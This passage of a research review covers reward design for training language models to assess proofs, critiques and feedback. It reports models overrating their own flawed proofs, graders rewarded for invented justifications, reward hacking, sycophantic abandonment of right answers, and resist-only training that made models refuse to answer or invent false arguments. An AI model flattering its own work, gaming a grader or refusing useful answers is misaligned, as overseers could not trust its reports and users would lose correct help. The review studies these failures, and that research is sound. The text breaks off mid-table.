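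The verifier judges other models' proofs. The model that writes the proofs, the *generator*, could use outside criticism to improve a proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

They therefore gave the generator a joint reward for its proof and its self-analysis:

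R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. The researchers calculate R_Z, the reward for the self-analysis, as R_score × R_meta, using the verifier's score as the right answer.

Take a fatally flawed proof, so that R_Y is 0. If the generator names the real flaw and scores its own proof 0, both parts of R_Z are 1:

0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × (1 × 1) = 0.24

If it claims that the proof is correct and scores it 1, R_score is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0:

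0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × (0 × 1) = 0

Scoring the proof 0 because of an invented flaw also gives a reward of 0, since R_meta is then 0. For a proof with only minor errors, the reward is 0.62 for an honest assessment and 0.50 for a false claim that the proof is perfect. For a correct proof, the reward is 1 if the generator recognises it as correct and 0.76 if it reports a fatal flaw that isn't there.

An unsure generator usually does best by reporting the outcome to which it assigns the higher probability. Suppose it assigns probability *p* to its proof being correct and 1 − *p* to the proof being fatally flawed. Its assessment can't change R_Y, so only the second term matters. Claiming correctness earns 0.24*p* on average, and reporting a flaw earns at most 0.24(1 − *p*), if the flaw it names is the real one. Claiming correctness therefore earns more when *p* is above one half. It may also earn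 more when *p* is somewhat lower if the generator can't locate the flaw, because a wrong guess about the flaw earns nothing.

Shao and colleagues then let the generator revise its proofs in rounds until it gave itself a perfect score. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proofs improved with more rounds. The verifier also rated the proofs that the generator scored highest clearly above its average proof. The paper doesn't compare this generator with one trained without the self-analysis reward, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from that reward.

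### Adding, multiplying or separating the rewards

DeepSeekMath-V2 multiplies the rewards for the verdict and the reasons, so a right score with entirely invented faults earns no reward. Wang and colleagues add them. Their judge gets 0 for the wrong label and 1 + λ × R_process for the right one, where R_process is 1 if the critique is sound and λ is at most 1.

With λ = 1, the first two verdicts on the page loader would receive rewards of 2 and 1, and the other two would receive 0. The average is 0.75, so the second verdict, with its invented ten-batch limit, would still score above average and become more likely. It would fall below average only once verdicts with the right label and good reasons outnumbered those with the wrong label. Adding is gentler than multiplying, but early in training it keeps rewarding labels that are right by luck.

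Multiplying the two rewards also has a drawback, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *OmniVerifier-M1*. They trained models to judge whether an image matches a written prompt and, if it doesn't, to show where the fault is. When the reward for the location depends on a correct label, a model that gives the right label 60% of the time can learn about locations from at most 60% of its attempts, because it gets no credit for finding the right spot if it then chooses the wrong label. The researchers therefore scored the label on all the images and used a second copy of the mismatched images to score only the location. Accuracy on a broad test rose from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for another.

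These gains are small, and separating the tasks could weaken the link between a verdict and its reasons. In the label task, a correct guess again earns full reward, so the model could become good at locating faults without using that skill to choose its label.

*OmniVerifier-M1* also avoids using a model to grade the reasons. The verifier draws a box around the fault, and a formula measures how far the box overlaps the correct one. This worked about as well as having a model grade written explanations (66.1% against 66.2% for one model, 67.1% against 67.0% for the other), and each score took about a thousandth of the time. A formula also reduces the opportunity for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes. For code, the equivalent might be a test that a program can run and that fails because of the reported fault. An author's reasons for rejecting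 a critique are harder to score with a formula, because they have to show that a fault is absent, whereas a box or a failing test is evidence that one exists.

When written reasons are unavoidable, grading them against a reference is much more reliable. In a small trial with 49 critiques, Wang and colleagues asked models whether each critique was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time without a reference and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a person's critique. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86%. DeepSeek's meta-verifier works without a reference, but unlike the models in this trial, it was trained on expert grades.

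Kong and colleagues also gave a grading model the mathematicians' own analysis of each proof. The grader then agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time, and they used its grades to train a verifier. Their comparison is the cleanest test of whether rewarding reasons also improves labels. A verifier trained on the label alone rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and rewarding the reasons as well raised this to 72.1%. Acceptance of valid proofs barely changed, from 65.5% to 66.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the five-point gain amounts to a few proofs. Still, the result is more encouraging than DeepSeek's, where better reasons left score accuracy unchanged.

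People can write only so many reference critiques. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 human critiques to teach a model what a good critique of a given pair of answers should mention, then applied it to another 48,000 pairs that had only labels. The grader marks each expected point as matched, missing or incorrect. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique's quality is

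q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets two points right, misses one and misstates one scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57. The judge receives this score as a bonus only if its label is right.

This formula lowers the score for omissions, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier doesn't check for. But it counts only the expected points, so a critique that covers all of them and adds an invented fault still scores 1. A reward for an author's verdict would need to check for both omissions and false claims. Otherwise, the author could use one good argument and two false ones to reject a critique and still be rewarded.

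Li and colleagues also use failed attempts for training. If every verdict in a group has the wrong label, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing. In that case, the system picks one verdict and shows the model which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right label. If the model's next attempt gets the label right, the system adds it to the group as a training example. Hiding the label matters because a model told that its answer was wrong can simply switch to the other one.

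### Judging someone else's critique of one's own work

DeepSeek's verifier finds faults in a proof, and its meta-verifier decides whether the faults the verifier names are real. An author responding to a reviewer has the same task as the meta-verifier, and both work from a problem, a proof and an analysis of the proof. Shao and colleagues trained the final verifier on both tasks and started the generator from the verifier's weights. The model that writes the proofs has therefore practiced judging critiques, though not critiques of proofs it had just written.

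That last difference could matter a great deal. The generator graded its own proofs too leniently until the researchers rewarded it for honest grading, and a model judging critiques of its own work might be just as lenient. Sentinel avoids this problem because it judges comments on other people's code and revises nothing.

The meta-verifier's own reasons also go unchecked. Its training rewards only the format and the predicted grade, so it can get full reward for a correct grade with an invented justification. It was built to close this same loophole in the verifier, and an author trained the same way would have it too. The grades are also too coarse for a review with several points, since a 0.5 doesn't show which of the named faults are real.

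Labels in mathematics are also more objective than in most other work. A proof with a missing case is incomplete regardless of anyone's preferences, but a grader would have to know a project's goals to judge whether its prototype needs error handling.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train an author model to give a reasoned verdict on an outside critique of its own work and reward it for both a correct verdict and correct reasons. *Critique-RL* (2025) and *RefCritic* use reinforcement learning to improve the reviewer. Most methods that train the author model reward its final answer or the change from its first answer to its second, with no verdict in between.

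Anyone who trains a model this way will have to choose the mix of valid and invalid critiques carefully. When Kong and colleagues added more expert-labelled proofs, most of them flawed, their verifier became too quick to reject proofs, catching 79.8% of invalid ones but accepting only 56.8% of valid ones. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added the repaired versions that passed a check by strong models. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while the share of invalid proofs caught fell only slightly, to 77.0%. Conversely, an author model trained mostly on valid critiques could learn to accept nearly everything, as the models tested on CRJudgeBench already do.

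Training on repaired work could also help. If a reviewer correctly reports that the shop function crashes on an empty list, a developer can fix the crash and keep the comment, which is then valid for the old code but not for the new. An author trained on both versions couldn't tell whether the comment is valid from how confident or detailed it sounds, and would have to read the code.

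## Training revision behaviour without a stated verdict

An author model can also learn to handle criticism without saying whether a critique is right. It answers, receives feedback and answers again, and the reward depends only on the two answers. A program with an answer key can compute the reward, so nobody has to label critiques or grade reasons.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models this way, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science questions that have definite right answers.

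### A reward for each transition

For each training question, the model writes several first answers. After each one, the training program inserts a short message, chosen at random from templates that oppose the answer, support it or neutrally ask for a check. The model then answers again. A judge marks both answers right or wrong, and the pair of marks determines the reward:

- wrong, then right: 1.0
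- right, then right: 0.6
- right, then wrong: −1.0
- wrong, then wrong: −0.1

The program picks the message's tone without regard to whether the first answer is right. A model would therefore do badly if it revised whenever the user objected or if it always kept its first answer.

One of the test questions asks how many peaks the carbon atoms of a cube-shaped molecule produce in a magnetic resonance spectrum. The right answer is 5. Suppose a model made four attempts at such a question during training, one for each transition. As with the page loader, GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

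| First answer → second answer | Final-answer reward | Relative to average | ReCrit reward | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.875 |
| 5 → 5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.6 | +0.475 |
| 5 → 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.125 |
| 3 → 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.225 |

A final-answer reward doesn't distinguish repairing an error from having none to repair, or abandoning the right answer from never finding it. If the correct answer is 5 and all four attempts in a group end there, each would get a reward of 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group, even if half the attempts had started at 3.

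ReCrit's reward would give those attempts different scores. The average would be 0.8, so the attempts that were right all along would score below it and become less likely. In principle, a model could get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the update mainly to the second answer, which can't change the first. First-answer accuracy fell slightly for the 4B model (from 39.2% to 37.9%) and rose slightly for the 9B model (from 45.3% to 46.6%), so there is no clear sign that the models learned to do this.

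The weights also determine how sure a model should be before it revises. After a wrong first answer, fixing it earns 1.1 more than failing to. After a right one, keeping it earns 1.6 more than breaking it. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer is right and *r* the probability that a revision would fix it if it is wrong, and assume that revising a right answer always breaks it. Revising then pays only if

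1.1 × r(1 − p) > 1.6 × p

In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule of this form for deciding whether to show a model extra context. The chance of a correction times its value must exceed the chance of harm times its severity. If a revision is certain to fix a wrong answer (r = 1), ReCrit's weights favour revising when *p* is below about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for a final-answer reward.

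An ideal learner could therefore also learn sensible revision from a final-answer reward, though it would be slightly more willing to change its answer. But under that reward, the score for a second answer depends heavily on how good the first one was. In the table, a model that sticks with 3 gets −0.5, as though it had made its answer worse. ReCrit reduces that penalty to −0.225 and keeps the heavy penalty for the attempt that did make its answer worse.

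*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different ordering in its revision reward for a model that checks its own answers. Leaving an answer alone earns zero. Among actual revisions, fixing a wrong answer ranks highest, followed by revising a wrong answer without success, needlessly revising a right one, and breaking a right one. ReCrit doesn't distinguish a needless edit from no edit, because it counts both as "right, then right". That hardly matters for a multiple-choice answer, but coding agents make many pointless edits, which ReCrit's reward would not discourage.

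### What the reward changed

Average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for the 4B model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for the 9B model. Models trained with GRPO and a final-answer reward reached only about 40.5% and 47.4%, respectively.

Nearly all of the improvement came from corrections. Before training, the 4B model corrected two of the 200 chemistry questions after feedback and none in the other two subjects. After training, it corrected 31% of its wrong answers, and the 9B model went from 5% to 25%. False reversals also rose, from about 4% to 15% of right answers for the 4B model and from 6% to 10% for the 9B model. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for the 4B model and from 0.50 to 0.58 for the 9B model. A model that ignores every critique would score 0.50, about the same as the untrained models.

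Xu and colleagues also added the parts of their method to the 9B model one at a time. These figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the three subjects:

| Version | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Transition reward, before tuning the weights | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
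| With tuned weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With more emphasis on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With the finalization module | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

The final-answer reward increased corrections and false reversals by almost the same amount, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With the transition reward, tuned weights and more emphasis on the second answer, corrections nearly tripled and false reversals fell below their original level. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a model can learn to revise more selectively without stating a verdict.

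The last row is harder to interpret. The finalization module is a separately trained model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks a final option. Xu and colleagues present it mainly as a way to make the answer format consistent. But it raised corrections by 5.4 points and false reversals by 2.9 points, so it was probably re-answering some questions. It accounts for the 9B model's entire rise in false reversals. Without it, the trained model scored 53.0%, still ahead of the best competing method at 48.9%.

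Even a small penalty for staying wrong affects how often the model corrects its answers. In a separate test, raising the penalty from zero to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%. Raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced corrections and led the model to abandon more right answers. A heavy penalty encourages a model to change its answer whenever it is unsure, even if it has no better one.

Xu and colleagues compared several fine-tuned versions and found that supervised fine-tuning did not make the models more selective. Stronger fine-tuning tended to raise corrections and false reversals together, and in the most heavily fine-tuned version, false reversals outnumbered corrections. They argue that fine-tuning teaches a model what good answers look like but not when a change is justified. However, their fine-tuning data consisted of questions with single answers and included no feedback or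 revisions, so the result is little evidence about fine-tuning on good responses to critiques.

### Feedback that makes no claim

The neutral message in the published transcripts reads, "Can you verify your reasoning? I want to make sure nothing was overlooked." On the question about the cube-shaped molecule, the model first answered 3 because it treated too many of the carbon atoms as equivalent. After the user asked it to verify its reasoning, without mentioning symmetry or carbon atoms, the model recounted them and reached 5.

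Xu and colleagues designed all the templates to prompt a second look without supplying subject knowledge. The messages therefore contain no specific claim for the model to judge valid or invalid. Even an opposing message sent after a wrong answer isn't a valid critique in the sense used here, because it doesn't identify a fault. ReCrit trains a model to re-check its own answer and decide which version to trust.

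Re-checking alone can correct many answers when the model has room to reason, as Lee's "Are you sure?" experiments showed. ReCrit's models corrected far fewer before training, and the training may have taught them mainly to rework the problem in the second turn.

That skill may not protect a model from a detailed and mistaken critique. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), Abbasloo and Cheng challenged models with real counterarguments, many of them wrong. Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone improved first answers, but the models still gave up right answers about as often as before. The same was true of SCoRe, a method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that gives a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first. SCoRe was developed because standard reinforcement learning over two attempts had left models making no corrections. Abbasloo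 and Cheng didn't test ReCrit, so we don't know how its models would respond to an argument as specific as the bug report about the page loader.

### What happens when a model learns only to resist

ReCrit's reward covers both right and wrong first answers. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows what can happen when training covers only one kind. In its test, the same user objection is sometimes good evidence and sometimes mere pressure, depending on how reliable the user is according to the prompt.

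Suppose the evidence favours answer A by three to one and the user insists on B. If the user is right 90% of the time, the objection favours B by nine to one. The combined odds are three to one for B, so the model should switch. If the user is right only half the time, the objection carries no information and the model should stay with A. Because the prompt states these numbers, the researchers can calculate the right response exactly.

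Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B resisted pressure 28% of the time and updated on good evidence 88% of the time. Yang and Yeung then fine-tuned it only on examples of resisting. The resulting model resisted every time, even when the pressure was worded in three styles that were not in the training data, but it updated on good evidence only 1% of the time. The average of the two rates fell from 0.58 to about 0.5.

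In examples of resisting, the right response is always to keep the answer. A model can fit them all with the rule "never change your answer", without considering how reliable the user is, so it has no reason to learn when it should change its answer. That rule also works for new styles of pressure, which is why the resistance carried over so well. ReCrit's weights would not help with such data, because if every first answer were right, only the rewards of 0.6 and −1.0 would apply. Abbasloo and Cheng write that penalising a model only for giving up right answers "would buy stability at the cost of revisability".

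The way models process feedback may add to the problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports that many of the same internal components drive yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. On one fact-checking test, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 points, but it also reduced updating on evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on who supplied it.

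This training doesn't always make updating worse. In nine of the twelve cases where it reduced yielding, updating got worse for evidence from at least one of the two sources. But on a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same Llama model yielded less and became more responsive to evidence. Adding examples of good updating also helped. On the fact-checking test, the mixed data cut yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved updating, though on other tests and models one of the two behaviours did not improve.

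### Training on both kinds of case

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had already mixed the two kinds of example. In its method, persuasion-balanced training, two small language models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, the method generates several replies in different roles, such as a speaker who argues logically or a listener who resists, which produces a tree of possible conversations.

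Each reply gets one point if it contains the right answer, plus the points of all the replies that follow from it. Suppose a listener with the right answer could either stand firm or give in. If standing firm leads to two later replies with the right answer, it scores 3. If giving in leads to none, it scores 0, and the pair becomes a training example that favours standing firm. When the listener starts with a wrong answer, the same scoring favours giving in to a speaker who has the right one. Examples of standing firm were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds before training with DPO.

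They then tested the models on new conversations. In half, a model with a right answer faced an argument for a wrong one, and in the other half it was the reverse. For Llama-3.1-70B, the percentages of right final answers were:

| Training | Started right | Started wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
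| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training on both kinds of example beat one-sided training even at the behaviour the one-sided training targeted. Training only to resist didn't help this model keep its right answers, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. On a separate "Are you sure?" test, the resist-only model lost only 0.4 points of accuracy when challenged, but it had started at only 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model.

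One-sided training also produced bad arguments. When another model correctly said that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, the resist-only model replied that the goal was an own goal by a German player. The model trained on both kinds of example accepted the correction.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also predicted whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, and were right about 96% of the time using only the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the proposed one. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to adopt whichever answer it assigned the higher probability, which works if it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one once someone mentions it.

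This strategy fails to judge critiques correctly when the model finds a wrong answer more plausible, however good the argument against it. It also needs a proposed answer to compare with the current one, so it can't assess a critique that correctly reports that the shop function crashes on an empty list but proposes no replacement code.

Rewards can also target the use of evidence directly. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave models opposing pieces of evidence on the same question while a user always insisted on the same position. One part of the reward measured whether pressure moved the response, and others measured whether the response followed the evidence. Removing the pressure part from Llama-3.1-8B's training increased the effect of pressure about fivefold but barely changed faithfulness to the evidence. Removing one of the evidence parts halved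 faithfulness and had a much smaller effect on resistance to pressure. The same language model helped to calculate both the rewards and these scores, so an independent measure might show more overlap between the two effects. An existing sycophancy benchmark confirmed part of the result, as five trained models adopted wrong answers suggested by a user about 16 points less often, but it didn't test whether they still accepted good corrections.

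### Cheap labels, hidden judgments

None of these methods needs anyone to decide whether a critique is valid. By contrast, programmers had to check hundreds of code review comments for CRJudgeBench, and DeepSeek needed mathematicians to grade analyses of proofs. ReCrit needs only questions with known answers, and persuasion-balanced training used conversations between models with seven or eight billion parameters to train one with seventy billion. The reward also depends on the model's final answer, so a model gets no reward for writing a convincing verdict and then ignoring it.

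This saves the most work when a program can check the answer. For an essay or a software design, someone would have to judge both versions, which could be harder than judging one specific complaint. Xu and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers and a single round of feedback, and they note that open-ended work would need better judges.

However, the reward doesn't show how the model judged the critique. A right answer that stays right is as ambiguous as the unchanged page loader. If a wrong answer becomes right, the model earns the full 1.0 even if the reviewer named the wrong fault and the model found the real one by chance. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, where they can't tell whether a model has been persuaded or is only saying that it agrees.

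ReCrit's models write out some reasoning before each answer, but the reward doesn't depend on whether that reasoning is sound. In one published transcript, the model had to say why a method for calculating how water vapour absorbs sunlight is so efficient. It first rejected option B, which mentioned precomputed tables, because it believed the method was a formula and needed no tables. When asked to verify its reasoning, it chose B and praised the tables for their speed. It never mentioned its earlier objection, so a reader can't tell whether it had found a mistake in that argument or just dropped it.

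## Explicit verdicts compared with implicit acceptance or refusal

A model that never states a verdict still accepts some critiques by acting on them and rejects others by ignoring them. It is therefore a classifier of critiques, like a model that writes its verdicts down. If we know which critiques are valid, we can compare the two models by the share of valid critiques each accepts and the share of invalid critiques each accepts.

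Acceptance or refusal should be counted by whether the model changes its work, because its wording can mislead. When Lee asked models "Are you sure?", OLMo-2 7B began about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

### Answers gained and answers lost

Accepting a valid critique helps only if the author then repairs the work, and accepting an invalid one hurts only if the revision breaks something. The net gain in correct answers is therefore

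net gain = V × A_V × f − I × A_I × d

V and I are the numbers of valid and invalid critiques, and A_V and A_I are the shares of each that the author accepts. The *fix rate* f is the share of accepted valid critiques that lead to correct work. The *damage rate* d is the share of accepted invalid critiques that lead to wrong work. The formula assumes that valid critiques are about wrong work and invalid ones are about correct work, so it leaves out cases like the incomplete proof that a reviewer wrongly called circular.

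This is Lee's formula for the change in accuracy, with each rate split into two factors. The correction rate is A_V × f, and the false reversal rate is A_I × d. The split is useful because a verdict directly controls only which critiques the author accepts, and revising well afterwards is a separate skill.

In a hypothetical example, an author has 80 correct answers, which all receive invalid critiques, and 20 wrong answers, which all receive valid ones. The fix rate is 0.5 and the damage rate is 0.7.

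| Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted | Answers repaired | Answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 56 | −46 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 5.6 | +3.4 |
| 90% | 20% | 9 | 11.2 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Accepting 20% of invalid critiques instead of 10% turns a gain into a loss, with the break-even point at about 16%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers repaired, falls only slightly, from (0.93 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.69 to (0.86 + 0.45) / 2, or about 0.66. An author that ignores every critique scores only 0.5, even though ignoring every critique would now be the better policy.

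Listening to critiques pays only if

A_V / A_I > (I × d) / (V × f)

In the illustration the right-hand side is 5.6, so the author must accept valid critiques at more than 5.6 times the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. Real judges can fall far short of this ratio. On the code review comments that Pan and colleagues collected, it was 1.6 for their trained judge, Sentinel, and 1.2 for GLM-5.3.

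Assuming that 80 of every 100 critiques are invalid is harsh, though. In Lin and colleagues' data, developers accepted about 36 of every 100 CodeRabbit comments they replied to, rejected about 24 as false alarms and rejected another 32 for other reasons. The next table applies the judges' acceptance rates to these mixes, treating accepted comments as valid and keeping the same invented rates for fixes and damage.

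| Acceptance rates | Illustration | CodeRabbit, only false alarms count as invalid | CodeRabbit, all rejected comments count as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | −46 | +1 | −21 |
| GLM-5.3 | −35 | +4 | −13 |
| Sentinel | −25 | +7 | −7 |
| Perfect judgment | +10 | +18 | +18 |

A better judge always helps, but the mix of critiques determines whether an imperfect judge does better than ignoring the reviewer. The damage rate matters just as much, and 0.7 is probably too high for code, where many needless edits leave the program working. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports a measured figure for a model that revised its own answers without any critique. The model was trained only on sequences of wrong answers, and it changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At that damage rate, the author in the illustration that accepts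 90% of valid critiques could accept almost 30% of invalid ones before it did worse than ignoring the reviewer.

### Room to reason before answering

Most of the evidence on whether writing out a judgment improves the acceptance rates comes from prompting experiments. Researchers changed the instructions or the space for a reply but did not train the models to judge critiques.

Lee challenged models on the same questions under two reply-length limits, then read off the final answer. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

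| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

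Room for longer replies turned a small loss into a gain in all three cases, almost entirely because the models corrected more wrong answers. They did not get much better at keeping right ones. With short replies, a standing instruction not to change its answer without a reason only reduced Qwen3-4B's false reversals from 7.9% to 7.3%.

Lee's challenge did not include a fault for the models to judge, so they probably used the space to work through the question again. Doing so could raise the fix rate in the formula without making the author better at telling valid critiques from invalid ones.

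Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, come closer to measuring acceptance of bad input on its own. They added a wrong suggestion to a question, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by an incorrect option, and asked for an answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B otherwise got right, it adopted the wrong suggestion 38.3% of the time when answering directly and 8.2% after reasoning. Reasoning also lowered the rate for four of the other five models, but raised it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 8.1% to 17.2%.

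Every suggestion in the experiment was wrong, so it didn't test how the model handles good suggestions, and a model that had become resistant to all suggestions would have scored just as well. *SWAY* (2026) shows that this risk is real. It prompts the model to consider a question under the user's assumption and under the opposite one before answering. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, but on some questions Claude Haiku began to lean against users who sounded confident.

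Reasoning also depends on having evidence to assess. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested whether models could tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, a task at which people do only slightly better than chance. When the user contradicted the model's judgment, reasoning models abandoned a right answer in 17.3% of trials and other models in 21.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The text of a review offers few facts that a model could check. Even sound reasoning may not determine the final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning stayed correct under pressure while their final answer changed to a wrong one.

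### Asking whether the claim is true

A model that can recognise a false claim may not do so while working on another task. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this by giving seven models false statements in five languages. One prompt asked directly whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for search terms for an exam or a professor asked for papers on the same statement.

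Most of the models objected less often when the false statement came inside a request for help. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to such requests contained an objection, and models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. A model told only to revise its work in response to a comment is in a similar position, since its main task is to produce new work and checking the comment is incidental. The parallel is loose, because the false statements were about the world and not about the model's own work.

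The two Qwen 3.5 models had a smaller gap than the others. Over 95% of their reasoning traces contained the word "wait", usually a sign that the model had stopped to check something, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute". Objections became more common, and for some models in English they were as common as with the direct question. But some models also objected to true statements more often. An author prompted this way might reject more valid critiques as well as more invalid ones.

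*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports an experiment that closely matches the comparison between explicit verdicts and implicit acceptance or refusal. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, the model answered first and then received the conflicting answer and its reasoning in a follow-up message. In the other, the same model saw the question and both answers side by side and chose the more accurate one.

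Whenever the model's own answer was wrong, the researchers picked a right answer as the rebuttal. The answer key therefore shows which rebuttals were valid. Accepting one means adopting its answer, so the fix rate and the damage rate are both 1. From the average acceptance rates one can work out the net gain per 100 rebuttals for different mixes:

| How the rebuttal arrived | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Net gain, 50 invalid | Net gain, 80 invalid |
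|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | +10.6 | −22.9 |
| Side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | +12.3 | −13.7 |
| Follow-up: "The answer should be C" | 92.9% | 75.7% | +8.6 | −42.0 |

Side-by-side judging did best with both mixes. The bare assertion in the last row persuaded the models more often than a full argument did, so an author that accepts a critique without giving an explicit verdict may be responding to its tone.

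Nearly all of the average improvement with an even mix, however, came from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which had accepted 80% and 67% of the invalid follow-ups. For the other six models, the gap between the two acceptance rates was on average the same in both conditions. Five of them became harder to persuade, whether the follow-up was right or wrong, and GPT-4o mini became easier to persuade. Being harder to persuade helps when most critiques are wrong, even if a model is no better at telling which ones are right.

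A model asked for an explicit verdict may never choose to revise. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes a run in which OLMo-3 7B reviewed its own answers to school arithmetic problems and had to reply KEEP or CHANGE. In 1,301 cases, it wrote KEEP 869 times and gave no clear decision 432 times, which the program treated as KEEP. It never wrote CHANGE, although more than half of its answers were wrong.

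### Critique inside the answer or in a separate step

An author model can also judge either while it writes or in a separate step. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue for a separate step in *Knowing When to Critique*. Their system calls a model four times. The first call drafts an answer, and the second assesses the draft without changing it. The third critiques the draft in light of that assessment, and the fourth resolves any contradictions and writes the final answer.

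On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 94.1% with this system and 70.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Leaving out the assessment lowered the score to 75.3%. To test mixing critique into the answer, the researchers added the line "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight other methods. All eight scored lower, and one that refines its own answers fell from 75.9% to 18.2%.

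That added line is a poor proxy for critique during writing. It doesn't include an instruction to check what the model has written, and it may have led the model to treat ordinary questions as tricks. Separating critique from writing is also not enough by itself, since four other systems that monitor their own answers scored between 51.8% and 67.7%, all below ordinary prompting.

A simpler comparison gives a smaller estimate. Adding only the assessment step to step-by-step prompting raised the TruthfulQA score from 70.4% to 77.6%, though the 70.4% figure comes from an earlier paper. On tests of plain knowledge, where there was less to correct, the full system's lead over the next-best method was within sampling error. The full system still raised the TruthfulQA score of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 94.3% to 98.8%.

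### What trained verdicts add

A direct test would train two copies of the same author model on the same critiques, with only one copy stating a verdict, and compare their net gains. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest substitute is *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), in which the model judges its own answer without an outside critique.

In this method, a model solves a mathematics problem, judges in writing whether its solution is right, and tries again only if it judged the solution wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and correct judgments. The researchers compared it with two methods that always produce a second attempt and never state a verdict: plain training over two attempts, and SCoRe, which adds a bonus for improvement. The percentages below come from the MATH500 test set for the first two models and are averages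 over four mathematics tests for the third.

| Model | Training | First answer | Final answer | Gain from revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Two attempts | 62.1 | 64.0 | +1.9 |
| | SCoRe | 61.9 | 63.9 | +2.0 |
| | Verdict first | 62.2 | 65.2 | +3.0 |
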